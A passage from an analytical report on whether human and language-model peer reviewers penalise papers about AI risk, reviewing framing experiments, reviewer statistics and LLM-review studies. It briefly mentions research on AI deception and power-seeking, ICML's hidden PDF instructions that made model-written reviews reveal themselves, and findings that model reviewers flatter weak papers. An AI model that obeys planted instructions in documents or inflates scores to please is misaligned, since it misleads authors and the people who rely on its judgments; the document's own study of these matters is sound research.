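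The ICLR abstract didn't soften every claim. The preprint had AGI arriving "within the coming decades", and the ICLR abstract has "in coming years or decades". Both abstracts describe deception, goals that outgrow their training and power-seeking in almost the same words. ICLR accepted a paper arguing that AI might seek power, even if its abstract stopped short of the worst outcome.

### Premises and evidence

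Reviewers told both sets of authors that they had too little evidence, but only Ngo and his co-authors could do much about it. Researchers can look for deception and unexpected goals in existing models, so new experiments might strengthen or weaken their case. Growiec and Prettner assume that a takeover is possible and work out what it would mean for growth and welfare. More economic data would do little to persuade a referee who finds a takeover absurd, but that referee could still check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, as theorists often do with models they consider unrealistic.

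Referees may resist the premise partly because they are unfamiliar with the arguments for it. Growiec and Prettner cite research by Severin Field, who found that experts disagree about p(doom) partly because they differ in their exposure to the main safety arguments. Field also identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that could escape control. Growiec believes that most economists assume the first view without discussing it. A referee from that camp might call irreversible takeover "overly absolute" simply because the case for it was new to them, or might know the arguments well and reject them.

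The authors also learned different amounts from their rejections. Editors who desk-reject a paper often give authors almost no guidance, and the only revision that would address "outside our scope" is a change of topic. ICML at least told Ngo and his co-authors what the obstacle was. They could then add technical results, change the presentation or try a conference with other reviewers, and they seem to have done some of each.

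### What review texts can reveal

Review texts can show whether reviewers object to a topic or to the work itself. NeurIPS (2020) published the reviews of a theoretical paper on misaligned AI. One reviewer suggested adding examples of near-term harm but did not want to require them, because "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". Another called misalignment an important problem but wanted the authors to connect their model of human behaviour to the models that other researchers use. A reviewer who also thought the topic important objected that the theory relied on quite strong assumptions.

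These reviewers separated their opinion of the subject from their criticism of the work. If other reviewers wrote that long-term safety had no place at NeurIPS, their comments would be direct evidence of topic bias, which scores alone could not provide. Such comments may be more common in reviews of rejected papers, but NeurIPS makes few of those reviews public.

ICLR's public reviews would allow a broader test. Researchers could collect reviews in which a referee calls a paper speculative or asks for proof that its problem is real, and check whether safety papers get these comments more often than other papers with equally uncertain claims. The hard part would be deciding which claims are equally uncertain, but without that step, researchers couldn't rule out that safety papers are called speculative more often because more of them are.

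Reviewers may also conceal their real reasons. Someone who finds talk of extinction ridiculous can write that the definitions are too abstract, which sounds more professional. A sincere reviewer can be biased too, by looking harder for flaws in a paper whose conclusion they reject. Every flaw they find may be real, so the review will seem fair. To see the bias, one would have to find similar flaws that the same reviewer missed in papers they liked.

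### Why authors' accounts are partial evidence

An author who describes a rejection chooses which parts of the reviews to repeat. Growiec quotes a few phrases from two reports and says one was only four sentences long. Readers can't tell from these phrases whether the referees also praised the paper or found mistakes in the mathematics.

Readers of his account also don't have the draft that the referees saw. The published version went through another journal's review and may answer objections that the earlier draft did not. For example, if the note that the probabilities are only illustrations was added later, the complaint about subjective numbers was more reasonable than it looks now.

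Growiec calls himself a "doomer" and supports a pause in the race to AGI, and Ngo was defending his own work. Neither had much to gain from inventing a rejection, though, so their accounts are fairly good evidence that the rejections happened but worse evidence of why, especially where an author has to guess what an editor was thinking.

Several reports of a rejection may also have a single source. The critic was quoting Ngo about what happened to his paper at ICML, and the blogger may have heard the story from him or read the same post. The critic and the blogger disagree about the paper's merits, but that doesn't make their accounts of the rejection independent.

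Rejections that become public are also an unusual sample. Authors have little reason to write about their referees if their safety paper was accepted at the first attempt, or if they privately think the referees were right.

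## Experiments that change only a manuscript's topic or conclusion

An experiment can show whether referees look harder for flaws in papers whose conclusions they reject, which a single review can't. The experimenter writes two versions of a manuscript that differ in only one respect, such as the conclusion, and randomly assigns each referee one of them.

### Why random assignment helps

Conference papers that mention extinction differ from others in many ways, including quality. An experiment can send referees two versions of a manuscript with identical methods and data, so quality can't explain a difference in scores unless the change in topic or conclusion itself affects quality. Assigning referees at random tends to spread the strict and sceptical ones across both groups, and a significance test allows for the remaining imbalance.

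For the invented paper about the logging program, half the referees would get the extinction version and half the reliability version. The difference between the two groups' average scores would estimate the score penalty, though it wouldn't show how any one referee would have scored the other version.

These experiments can detect bias only if reviewers receive different versions of a manuscript. In 1982 Goldman and Katz submitted the same three protocols to 32 university ethics boards, 22 of which took part, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. That design can measure how inconsistent the boards are but not whether they are biased against a topic.

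### Results that referees did not want

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The journal promoted behaviourist psychology, so he assumed its reviewers did too. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once someone stops rewarding them for it. Critics of behaviourism said they do, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

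One group of referees saw results that favoured the behaviourist view. A second group saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the results went against it. A third saw no results at all. Mahoney got 67 reviews from his five groups, and his percentages imply 12 in the first group and 14 in the second. The mean ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | No results |
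|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

All three groups read the same description of the methods, yet the referees who disliked the results rated it much lower. The difference in recommendations, 1.4 points, is about 0.8 standard deviations. That is a large effect but an imprecise one. Mahoney's test statistic implies a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 2.7 points. (The confidence intervals he printed are centred on the test statistic instead of the difference in means, so they are no use here.)

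Because of a typing error, the methods section said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible, while the results showed 12 children. Only 3 of the 12 referees who were sent results favourable to their own view pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who were sent unfavourable results. This suggests that referees look harder for flaws when they reject the conclusion, but the groups were so small that the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more referee in the first group had noticed the error.

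A referee who is confident that rewards are harmless has some reason to suspect a mistake in a study that finds harm. That can justify reading the study closely, but it doesn't justify missing the same mistake in a study with the expected result.

The last two groups come closer to a test of framing. Both got the same kind of ambiguous data, but the discussion section interpreted the data in favour of behaviourism for one group and against it for the other. The mean recommendation was 0.5 with the favourable discussion and 1.4 with the unfavourable one. The difference was not significant, and it went in the opposite direction to the expected bias. But with 13 and 14 referees, Mahoney could have reliably detected only a difference of more than one standard deviation. A score of 0.5 on a scale that starts at 0 also leaves little room for a lower score.

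Later experiments support the main finding but suggest that Mahoney's estimate is too high. In 2010 Emerson and co-authors gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which found either a benefit or no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend it, found fewer errors and scored its methods higher, according to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a more recent psychology experiment that found a preference for significant results, but not a huge one. The article also reports that the few earlier experiments with similar designs generally found larger effects. This pattern is common because a small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

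### Politics and homeopathy

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) varied the political implication of a short report comparing the psychological wellbeing of student activists and non-activists. They sent the report to more and less liberal referees, and in half the copies they swapped the two groups wherever the results and discussion mentioned them. The referees thought they were trying out a new evaluation form. Their politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report publishable, but had little effect on how they rated it on specific scientific criteria.

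*A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy* (Resch, Ernst and Garrow, 2000) varied the treatment in a short report on obesity written for the study. It randomly assigned 398 reviewers to a version about a drug, hydroxycitrate, or a version about homeopathic sulphur. The journalist Geoff Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that reviewers rated the homeopathic version significantly lower for importance, but that none of eight more specific ratings, such as the one for methods, differed significantly. Garrow was surprised that the difference in overall ratings was so small. He thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance at an orthodox journal, and that few such trials appear because few people carry them out.

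This lower rating may not have been bias. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Green objected that Ernst's account of the study did not consider whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically valid or had any rationale. That matters because the same data can support two claims to very different degrees. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of giving a positive result for one that doesn't. If the treatment had a 50% chance of working beforehand, a positive result raises this to 94%. If it had a 1% chance, the same result raises it to only 14%. A reviewer who considers homeopathy implausible can therefore reasonably say the second paper contributes less, even though its methods are just as good.

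Researchers have also used the design outside journals. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) sent ethics boards research proposals that differed in how socially sensitive they were, and Forscher and colleagues (2019) varied the apparent race and gender of applicants on grant proposals.

### Telling reviewers about an earlier rejection

The closest example in machine learning varied a paper's history but not its content. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) recruited mostly master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates from five American universities. Participants who wrote a good review would be invited to review for ICML 2020, and 52 eventually were. All participants knew they were in an experiment on selecting reviewers, but not that it had a second purpose.

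Each participant reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. The first page had a small checklist. One version stated only that the authors had provided their code, and the other added that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019.

The 65 reviewers who saw the extra line gave overall scores 0.78 points lower, on a 10-point scale, than the 68 who didn't (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30, p = 0.036). On 5-point scales, they scored quality 0.46 points lower, clarity 0.44 lower and significance 0.36 lower. They also scored originality 0.21 lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals may be inaccurate because each paper had few reviews.

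Their standardised effect of −0.17 probably understates the bias, because they divided the difference by 4.5 points, the largest standard deviation possible on a 10-point scale. The p-value suggests that scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which would put the effect closer to −0.4.

An earlier rejection is weak evidence that a paper has problems, so a reviewer might reasonably take it into account, but the paper itself was the same. If one line on the first page can lower a paper's score by most of a point, a sentence about human extinction in the introduction might plausibly affect the score too. The analogy is limited, because a rejection is evidence of what other experts thought of the paper and a motivation is not.

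The result also applies only to novices, but they are a substantial part of the reviewer pool. About 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior people who had nominated themselves, and every submission went to at least one of them.

### How noise can look like bias

Experimenters can't always randomise the thing they want to study. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin randomly assigned reviewers for a 2017 web search conference to see authors' names or not, and gave each paper two reviewers of each kind. They concluded that seeing the names helped papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. But they couldn't assign fame at random, and papers by famous authors may also be better.

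To correct for this, they used a model of the form

log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁q + β₂w,

where π is the probability that a reviewer who sees the names recommends acceptance, q is the paper's merit, and w is 1 if the author is famous and −1 otherwise. If β₂ is not zero, the model indicates bias. Since nobody can observe merit, they substituted the mean score from the two reviewers who did not see the names.

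Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this substitution can produce a false finding of bias. The same thing would happen in a study of AI safety papers. Suppose safety papers are weaker than others by half a standard deviation on average, and no reviewer is biased. Researchers try to correct for merit by comparing papers with the same mean score from two reviewers. At the 2017 conference, scores from two reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.37. The reliability of their mean, r, is then

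r = (2 × 0.37) / (1 + 0.37) = 0.54.

Among papers with equal scores, the safety papers will still be weaker by (1 − r) × 0.5, or about 0.23 standard deviations. A weaker paper usually needs more luck to get the same score as a stronger one. Anyone who then judges the papers accurately will rate the safety papers lower, and the difference will look like a penalty. The comparisons of ICLR papers with equal scores have this problem too.

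Collecting more papers makes the problem worse, because it makes a false alarm more likely. In simulations with no bias at all, Stelmakh and colleagues found that a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could do so at least 50% of the time. The same could happen if merit affected acceptance in a way that did not fit the model's assumptions, or if the test treated several reviews by one person as independent. The researchers claim only that the test could not rule out a false alarm, not that the 2017 findings are wrong.

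A framing experiment randomly assigns each paper's framing, so framing has no systematic connection with merit. Noisy scores then make the estimated effect of framing less precise but don't bias it.

Even with randomisation, the way papers are assigned to reviewers can bias the results in two other ways. First, if lenient reviewers like to read about extinction and can see the framing when they bid on papers, they will choose the extinction version and raise its scores. Second, even if the organisers first split reviewers into two random groups, the matching software may assign papers to each group differently. Stelmakh and colleagues propose that reviewers bid without seeing the information under test, and that the organisers assign two reviewers to each paper before tossing a coin to decide who sees what.

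Those pairs also allow a simple test that doesn't require estimating the paper's merit. It uses only the pairs who disagree about whether to accept the paper. If framing makes no difference, the reviewer who rejects it is equally likely to have read either version. Suppose 100 pairs disagree, and in 62 of them the reviewer who read the extinction version rejects it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

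### A test for AI safety papers

None of these experiments varied how a paper on AI risk was framed, but the same methods would work. Experimenters would need unpublished technical papers that are hard to find online, and their authors' permission to use them. They would write two introductions of equal length for each paper, as in the invented case. Both would give an ordinary reason to care about the result, and one would add the danger of extinction. The abstracts would differ in the same way, but the title, experiments and conclusions would be identical.

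Reviewers would bid on a neutral summary that fits both versions. If they saw the real abstract first, those who find talk of extinction ridiculous might decline the paper, leaving that version with unusually sympathetic reviewers. Some reviewers may also accept the paper but never send a review, as 53 of the 187 people who received one did in the ICML experiment. The experimenters should therefore report how many reviewers of each version failed to finish.

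They could also leave the same small error in both versions, as Mahoney did by accident. If reviewers of the extinction version reported the error much more often, that would be good evidence that they had applied a stricter standard.

The number of reviews needed depends on the size of the penalty, d, in standard deviations of a single review. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the experimenters need

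n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

reviews of each version. The number 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.2, n is 393, so the whole experiment needs 786 reviews. At the ICML experiment's response rate, that means recruiting about 1,100 people, or 6% of ICLR's reviewers in 2026.

The earlier experiments were too small for a penalty of this size:

| Experiment | Reviews compared | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
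|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, favourable or unfavourable results | 26 | 1.10 |
| ICML 2020, earlier rejection | 133 | 0.49 |
| Emerson and co-authors, benefit or no difference | 210 | 0.39 |
| Resch and colleagues, drug or homeopathy | 398 (if all replied) | 0.28 |
| Proposed test | 786 | 0.20 |

A penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would be only about a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale, because Cortes and Lawrence's figures for NeurIPS 2014 imply that scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 1.23. A penalty of nearly this size would reduce a topic's acceptances by 62 per 1,000 papers at ICLR's acceptance threshold. Novices would be a poor choice as reviewers. If their scores vary by about 2 points, as they seem to have done in the ICML experiment, detecting this penalty would take about 1,000 reviews of each version.

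The formula assumes the reviews are independent, so reviewers must not discuss the paper before they submit their scores. It also assumes the experimenters analyse the scores. If they recorded only whether each reviewer would accept the paper, and the penalty lowered the share who would accept it from 27.4% to 21.2%, they would need about 750 reviews per version.

An experiment on a single paper would need the fewest reviews, but that paper might be unusual. We would learn more about safety research in general from 20 papers, but the penalty would probably vary between them. If its standard deviation across papers were 0.15, the experiment would need about 500 reviews of each version to estimate the average penalty equally well.

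Reviewers' own views matter as well. Mahoney chose referees whose opinions he could guess, and Abramowitz and colleagues compared referees with different politics. An experiment on AI risk could ask reviewers afterwards how likely they think AI is to escape human control. But detecting a penalty that is 0.2 standard deviations larger among sceptics than among believers would take four times as many reviews as detecting an overall penalty of 0.2, even if the two groups were the same size. Researchers could also test the opposite complaint by giving people who evaluate proposals on existential risk two versions of a study, one of which concludes that the danger is exaggerated.

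### Deception and recognition

Reviewers who know an experiment is about extinction may hide their dislike of the topic, so the experimenters would have to keep the experiment's purpose secret. Robin Fox, who edited the journal that published the homeopathy study, objected in an editorial that editors and reviewers depend on trust. Garrow replied that he didn't see how anyone could get reliable evidence about peer review without some harmless deception. Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) likewise said they could not have done their earlier study of referees with informed consent, and they told the participants afterwards. Of the 57 referees who answered Mahoney's follow-up questionnaire, 13 reacted negatively, mostly because he had deceived them.

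The ICML experiment was a reasonable compromise. Participants knew that they weren't deciding whether to accept a real submission, and those who reviewed well got what they had been promised. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) also reports that authors appreciated the free reviews. A conference could go further and announce that some papers in the coming year will be part of an experiment, without saying which papers or what the experiment is about. Replacing the reviewers with language models would avoid deceiving anyone, but the models might not react as human reviewers do.

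Conferences can also run experiments on real submissions. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned each of the 657 papers submitted to an academic conference to two reviewers who saw the authors' identities and two who didn't. In 2020, ICML compared two ways of starting reviewers' discussions on about 1,500 papers. Changing the introduction of a real submission would be harder to defend, since the authors' careers may depend on the outcome.

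Larger experiments are harder to keep secret. One of Garrow's regular reviewers rang him because colleagues had received what looked like the same paper with slight differences. AI safety is a small field, so hundreds of copies of a single paper would probably attract attention. If the experiment used 20 papers instead, only about 40 people would see each one. The experimenters should ask reviewers at the end whether they recognised the paper or guessed the purpose, and should decide in advance how to treat those who did. If suspicious reviewers tried to appear fair, the experiment would underestimate the penalty.

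### When the motivation is part of the paper

A reviewer could argue that the two versions differ in merit because a weak reason for doing a study weakens the paper. Green made the same kind of objection to the homeopathy study. It has less force here because the treatment was the subject of that trial, whereas both versions in this test report the same fault in an AI agent and differ only in one reason for caring about it.

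Collecting separate scores for quality and significance, as NeurIPS does, would help. Lower quality scores for identical experiments would be hard to defend, and reviewers gave such scores in Mahoney's experiment and at ICML. If only significance scores fell, as importance scores did in the homeopathy study, the result would be ambiguous. Reviewers might have unfairly ignored the ordinary reason once they had read the other one, or they might have thought the extra claim made the paper less useful to readers.

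A third version could help to tell these apart. It would replace the sentence about extinction with an equally speculative promise that few reviewers object to, such as that the result may one day help bring robots into every home. If reviewers marked both speculative versions down by the same amount, they would be objecting to speculation in general. If they marked down only the extinction version, that would be evidence of a double standard, provided that independent experts had first judged the two claims about equally well supported. Many of those experts would reject the premise about extinction, so getting them to agree on a matching claim might be harder than obtaining another 393 reviews.

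## Language models as reviewers of papers about risk

A language model can review two versions of a manuscript as often as an experimenter likes, which makes experiments on framing much easier to run. How models judge papers also matters outside these experiments, because people already use models to write many of the reviews they submit to conferences under their own names.

### What reviewers do and what the rules allow

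For its 2026 meeting, ICLR let reviewers use a language model to improve the grammar and clarity of their reviews, as long as they disclosed this and took responsibility for the content. It warned that having a model write the whole review could breach its code of ethics, for example by exposing a confidential manuscript.

Many reviewers seem to have used AI to write their reviews anyway. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran AI-detection software on the reviews, classing 15,899 as entirely generated and finding some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells this software, so it has an interest in finding a problem. But when it ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, it classed none of them as entirely generated. ICLR papers get about four reviews each, so if the generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of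 papers would have had at least one.

ICLR's organisers ran two detectors of their own for AI-generated text and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely generated. They asked area chairs to treat the flag as one sign of low quality, so a generated review could still count towards a decision.

ICML assigned each of its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing the review. To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF for a model to include two odd phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. ICML rejected 497 papers as a penalty. This method mostly catches people who paste in a model's output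 unchanged, so the real number of violations was probably higher.

AAAI, another large AI conference, officially introduced model-generated reviews for 2026. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each paper received one in the first round, alongside two human reviews.

### Lenient reviews and weak papers

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 gave an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi attributes the higher scores to the models' tendency to please. However, the comparison doesn't control for which papers were reviewed, and reviewers who had a model write their reviews may have been assigned different papers from those who wrote their own.

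Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who had a model's help scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written with a model's help 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points looked like a bias in models towards their own kind of prose.

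Once Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality, model-assisted reviews no longer appeared to favour papers written with a model's help. These reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and papers written with a model's help were more often weak. Reviews that the researchers generated entirely with a model were worse still, because their scores were so similar that they barely separated good papers from bad ones.

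### The LLM-REVal simulation

The claim that model reviewers underrate papers about risk comes from *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They simulated a conference in which models wrote and reviewed papers. They started with 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. A program then wrote a competing paper from each submission's keywords, using DeepSeek-R1 for ideas and DeepSeek-V3 for the text. It predicted the results instead of running experiments.

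A second program, also using DeepSeek-R1, simulated three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and an area chair. Each reviewer gave a score from 1 to 10 before and after the reply, and the area chair gave one score. The program accepted a paper if the seven scores averaged at least 6. It sent most of the others back to be revised in line with the reviews, up to five times.

| | Human-written papers | Model-written papers |
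|---|---|---|
| Mean score, first round | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted, first round | 49% | 78% |
| Mean score of revised papers, before revision | 5.66 | 5.79 |
| Mean score of the same papers, after one revision | 6.02 | 6.09 |

Human judges disagreed with the model. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the biggest lead and asked people with graduate-level training in computer science which paper was better. Without knowing who wrote each paper, the judges chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3% of the time.

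The simulation accepted every model-written paper within two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers were still below the acceptance threshold after five. Li and colleagues noticed that low-scoring human-written papers were disproportionately about bias, risks, attacks and limitations. They then counted negative words in the abstracts and found that human-written papers with more negative words scored lower. They present this as a trend and don't report how many points a critical paper loses.

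This is weak evidence for a penalty on AI safety papers. The word list includes "risk", "threat" and "misalignment", but also "gap", "sparsity" and "challenging", which could appear in almost any technical abstract. It doesn't include "extinction", and none of the ten topics was AI safety. About five papers never got in. Li and colleagues conclude that experts valued these papers, but real ICLR reviewers had given them lukewarm scores of around 5 out of 10, and ICLR accepted one.

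The design also fails to separate topic from quality. Li and colleagues tested the effect of writing style by having a model rephrase human-written papers without changing their content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the mean score from 5.69 to 5.94, closing most of the gap between human-written and model-written papers. But they made no such edit to the critical statements, so papers with many negative words may have scored lower for some other reason.

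Among model-written papers, scores even rose with the number of negative words, which is odd if the reviewer marks papers down for their subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that these papers discuss the same problems in a more positive tone. That may be right, and rewriting the human-written abstracts in both tones would test this explanation.

They print a sample review of a paper on whether language models make unfair predictions from tables of data, and it suggests another explanation. All three simulated reviewers called the subject important but marked the paper down, mainly because it confirmed known biases without offering a new remedy. Its final average score was 5.14. A safety paper that documents a danger without fixing it could lose marks for the same reason, but so could a paper that documents a problem unrelated to safety, such as slow training, without solving it.

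### Cautious wording, prestige and reputation

Wang and colleagues did edit papers. They took 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a quarter of them rejected, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score each one on a scale from 0 to 10. They then changed one thing at a time and measured how far the mean score moved:

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper said to come from a world-leading lab | +0.21 | +0.29 |
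| Paper said to come from a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Key claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Key claims reworded neutrally | −0.03* | −0.07* |
| Key claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Research field described as flourishing | +0.16 | +0.03* |
| Research field described as stagnant | −0.06* | −0.31 |
| Confident reply to the review, with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

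*Not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues say that cautious wording lowered scores and bold wording made almost no difference. Their figures support this for Gemini 2.5 but not for GPT 5.1, which lowered scores nearly as much for bold claims as for cautious ones.

Even so, a penalty for caution would matter for contested framings. Human reviewers often tell authors to tone down speculative claims, and Ngo and his co-authors changed "will likely" to "could" between versions of their paper on the alignment problem. If a later reviewer is a language model, the same edit could lower the paper's score. The penalty would not always be unfair, because a tentative result can be worth less than a firm one. But here the evidence was the same in every version, and a reviewer should prefer the wording that fits it.

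The penalty for a lesser-known institution is the largest in the table. The main conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so the penalty should rarely apply there unless a model recognises the paper or finds it online. It would matter more at journals and funders that tell reviewers who the author or applicant is, and there it could hurt independent safety researchers.

Changing the description of the field most resembles topic bias. Wang and colleagues gave the models summaries of related work that made the area sound either healthy or exhausted, and each model reacted to one of the two. A reviewing system that searches for background reading could be influenced by a field's poor reputation in the same way. If it found several essays dismissing extinction as science fiction, it might lower the score of a sound experiment that mentions extinction.

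Language models may also give too much weight to introductions. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that reviewing systems could give about the same rating to a paper's title, abstract and introduction alone as to the complete paper. Authors usually explain why a danger matters in those parts. The study also found that generated reviews matched authors' stated limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did, so disclosing limitations may also hurt a paper's chances. The systems it tested are old, and newer models may take more of the paper into account.

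### Forty-eight AI safety submissions

Unlike these studies, *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) used a sample of AI safety papers. It covered 48 papers on safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, of which the conferences had accepted half and rejected half. Jin extracted 670 concerns from the reviews, the authors' replies and the area chairs' recommendations. Of these, 79 were decisive, meaning that the area chair treated them as reasons to reject.

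Jin then ran four public reviewing systems on the papers, three times each, and checked which concerns they found. Three systems ran on Claude Opus, two of those also ran on GPT-4o, and the fourth ran only on GPT-4o:

| System | Decisive concerns found (rejected papers) | Concerns wrongly marked decisive (accepted papers) |
|---|---|---|
| L, Claude Opus | 68% | 49% |
| A, Claude Opus | 65% | 36% |
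| O, Claude Opus | 22% | 37% |
| L, GPT-4o | 26% | 25% |
| A, GPT-4o | 37% | 55% |
| M, GPT-4o | 31% | 10% |

The best systems found about two thirds of the problems that got real safety papers rejected, but they were poor at judging how much a problem matters. System L on Claude Opus raised about ten concerns per paper and called roughly half of them decisive, whether the conference had accepted the paper (49%) or rejected it (52%). In one case, the human reviewers noted that a paper's main measure lacked formal validation, a moderate concern that the authors resolved. The system escalated this to a fatal flaw, stating that the measure did not capture what it was supposed to.

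Jin defines accepted papers as having no decisive concerns, so every decisive concern the system flags in one counts as an error, even if the system identified a problem that the area chair missed. Jin also used language models to extract and match the concerns, though people checked samples of the results.

Jin didn't design the benchmark to measure bias between topics, and it can't, because it contains only safety papers, chosen partly to keep reviewing norms constant. The systems may exaggerate flaws just as much in papers on image compression. Running the systems on 48 papers of similar quality from another field would show whether safety papers get more false alarms.

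### Why a model is easier to test

Experiments on people have to compare different reviewers, but the same model can score two versions of a paper because it keeps no memory of the first unless someone supplies it. The difference between its scores directly estimates the penalty for that paper.

This saves a great many reviews. The confidence interval that Wang and colleagues report for cautious wording implies that its effect on Gemini 2.5 varied between papers with a standard deviation of about 0.54 points. If a mention of extinction varied as much in its effect, an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of a quarter of a point would take

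n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.54² / 0.25² ≈ 37 papers,

or 74 reviews. The equivalent experiment on people needs 786. None of these studies made that edit, even though it would be cheap.

A model's reviews of the same text vary, so a careful experimenter would average several runs of each version. Relying on one model is a bigger limitation, because its 74 reviews are evidence about that model only. In Jin's benchmark, switching from Claude Opus to GPT-4o with the same instructions halved System L's false alarms but raised System A's from 36% to 55%. A penalty found in one model could be absent from another, or from the next release of the same one.

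### From simulated scores to real decisions

In the LLM-REVal simulation, the average review score alone determined each paper's outcome, whereas a real area chair can discount a poor review or overrule all the reviewers. If a model wrote one of a paper's four reviews and took off half a point because the paper mentioned extinction, the mean score would fall by only 0.125, and the area chair might already have a warning that the review was AI-generated.

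Li and colleagues tested their simulated reviewers against 100 real ICLR decisions, and the reviewers got 73.7% right, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test used rejected papers with official scores of 4 or less and accepted papers with scores of 6 or more, which left out many of the borderline cases where an area chair's judgement matters most.

Sharma and colleagues found that area chairs who used a model to help write their recommendations were more likely to accept a paper than other area chairs were at the same reviewer scores. Recommendations generated entirely by a model tended to be harsher, so the area chairs were probably not just passing on a model's verdict. A bias measured in the model alone could therefore be smaller or larger in their decisions.

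ICLR's public data would allow a test on real reviews. Pangram has published its results for the 2026 meeting, so researchers could take papers that received both human and generated reviews and compare the gap in scores for safety papers with the gap for other papers. They would have to control for quality, as Sharma and colleagues did. Suppose generated reviews add 0.6 points to weak papers and nothing to strong ones. If 60% of safety papers and 40% of other papers are weak, the average gap will be 0.36 points for safety papers and 0.24 for the rest. The models will seem to favour safety research, even though the difference comes only from the larger share of weak papers.

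## Unpopular topics and novel proposals in medical research funding

Funders usually announce only the projects they support, so outsiders can't tell whether proposals on an unpopular topic failed because reviewers disliked the topic, because the proposals were weak or because the money ran out. Medicine offers better evidence than most fields. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes over $34 billion a year in research grants, according to *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, and its staff have analysed both successful and unsuccessful applications. Researchers have also run experiments inside real grant competitions at an American medical school.

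The NIH studies concern the R01, a grant for projects that scientists propose themselves. A panel of specialists, called a study section, judges each application. Three members review it first, and the panel then discusses roughly the half of its applications that were rated better. Each discussed application gets a score from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), and most also get a percentile rank, which corrects for strict and lenient panels. One of 24 institutes and centres, such as the National Cancer Institute, then decides whether to fund the application, based on the score, its own priorities and its remaining funds.

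### Topics with low award rates

Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, tried to explain why Black scientists are less likely than white scientists to win NIH grants. They analysed 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015, when the NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists.

They used word2vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, to sort the applications into 150 topics. The NIH funded 16.3% of all applications, but the rate ranged from 7.5% for a topic on ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one on the sense of smell. The rate differed from the average at the 1% significance level for 56 topics, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

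Black scientists submitted 37.5% of their applications on eight of the 150 topics, and six of the eight had award rates significantly below average. These topics mostly concerned health disparities and ways of helping patients directly, rather than basic biology. White scientists who applied on the same topics also did worse than usual.

According to the abstract, topic choice accounts for over 20% of the funding gap, but this figure applies only to applications that reached discussion. Among these, Black applicants' chance of an award was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of comparable white applicants, and 2.5 points lower once Hoppe and colleagues controlled for topic. The gap was larger at the earlier stage, when panels chose which applications to discuss, and controlling for topic reduced it only from 8.6 points to 8.2.

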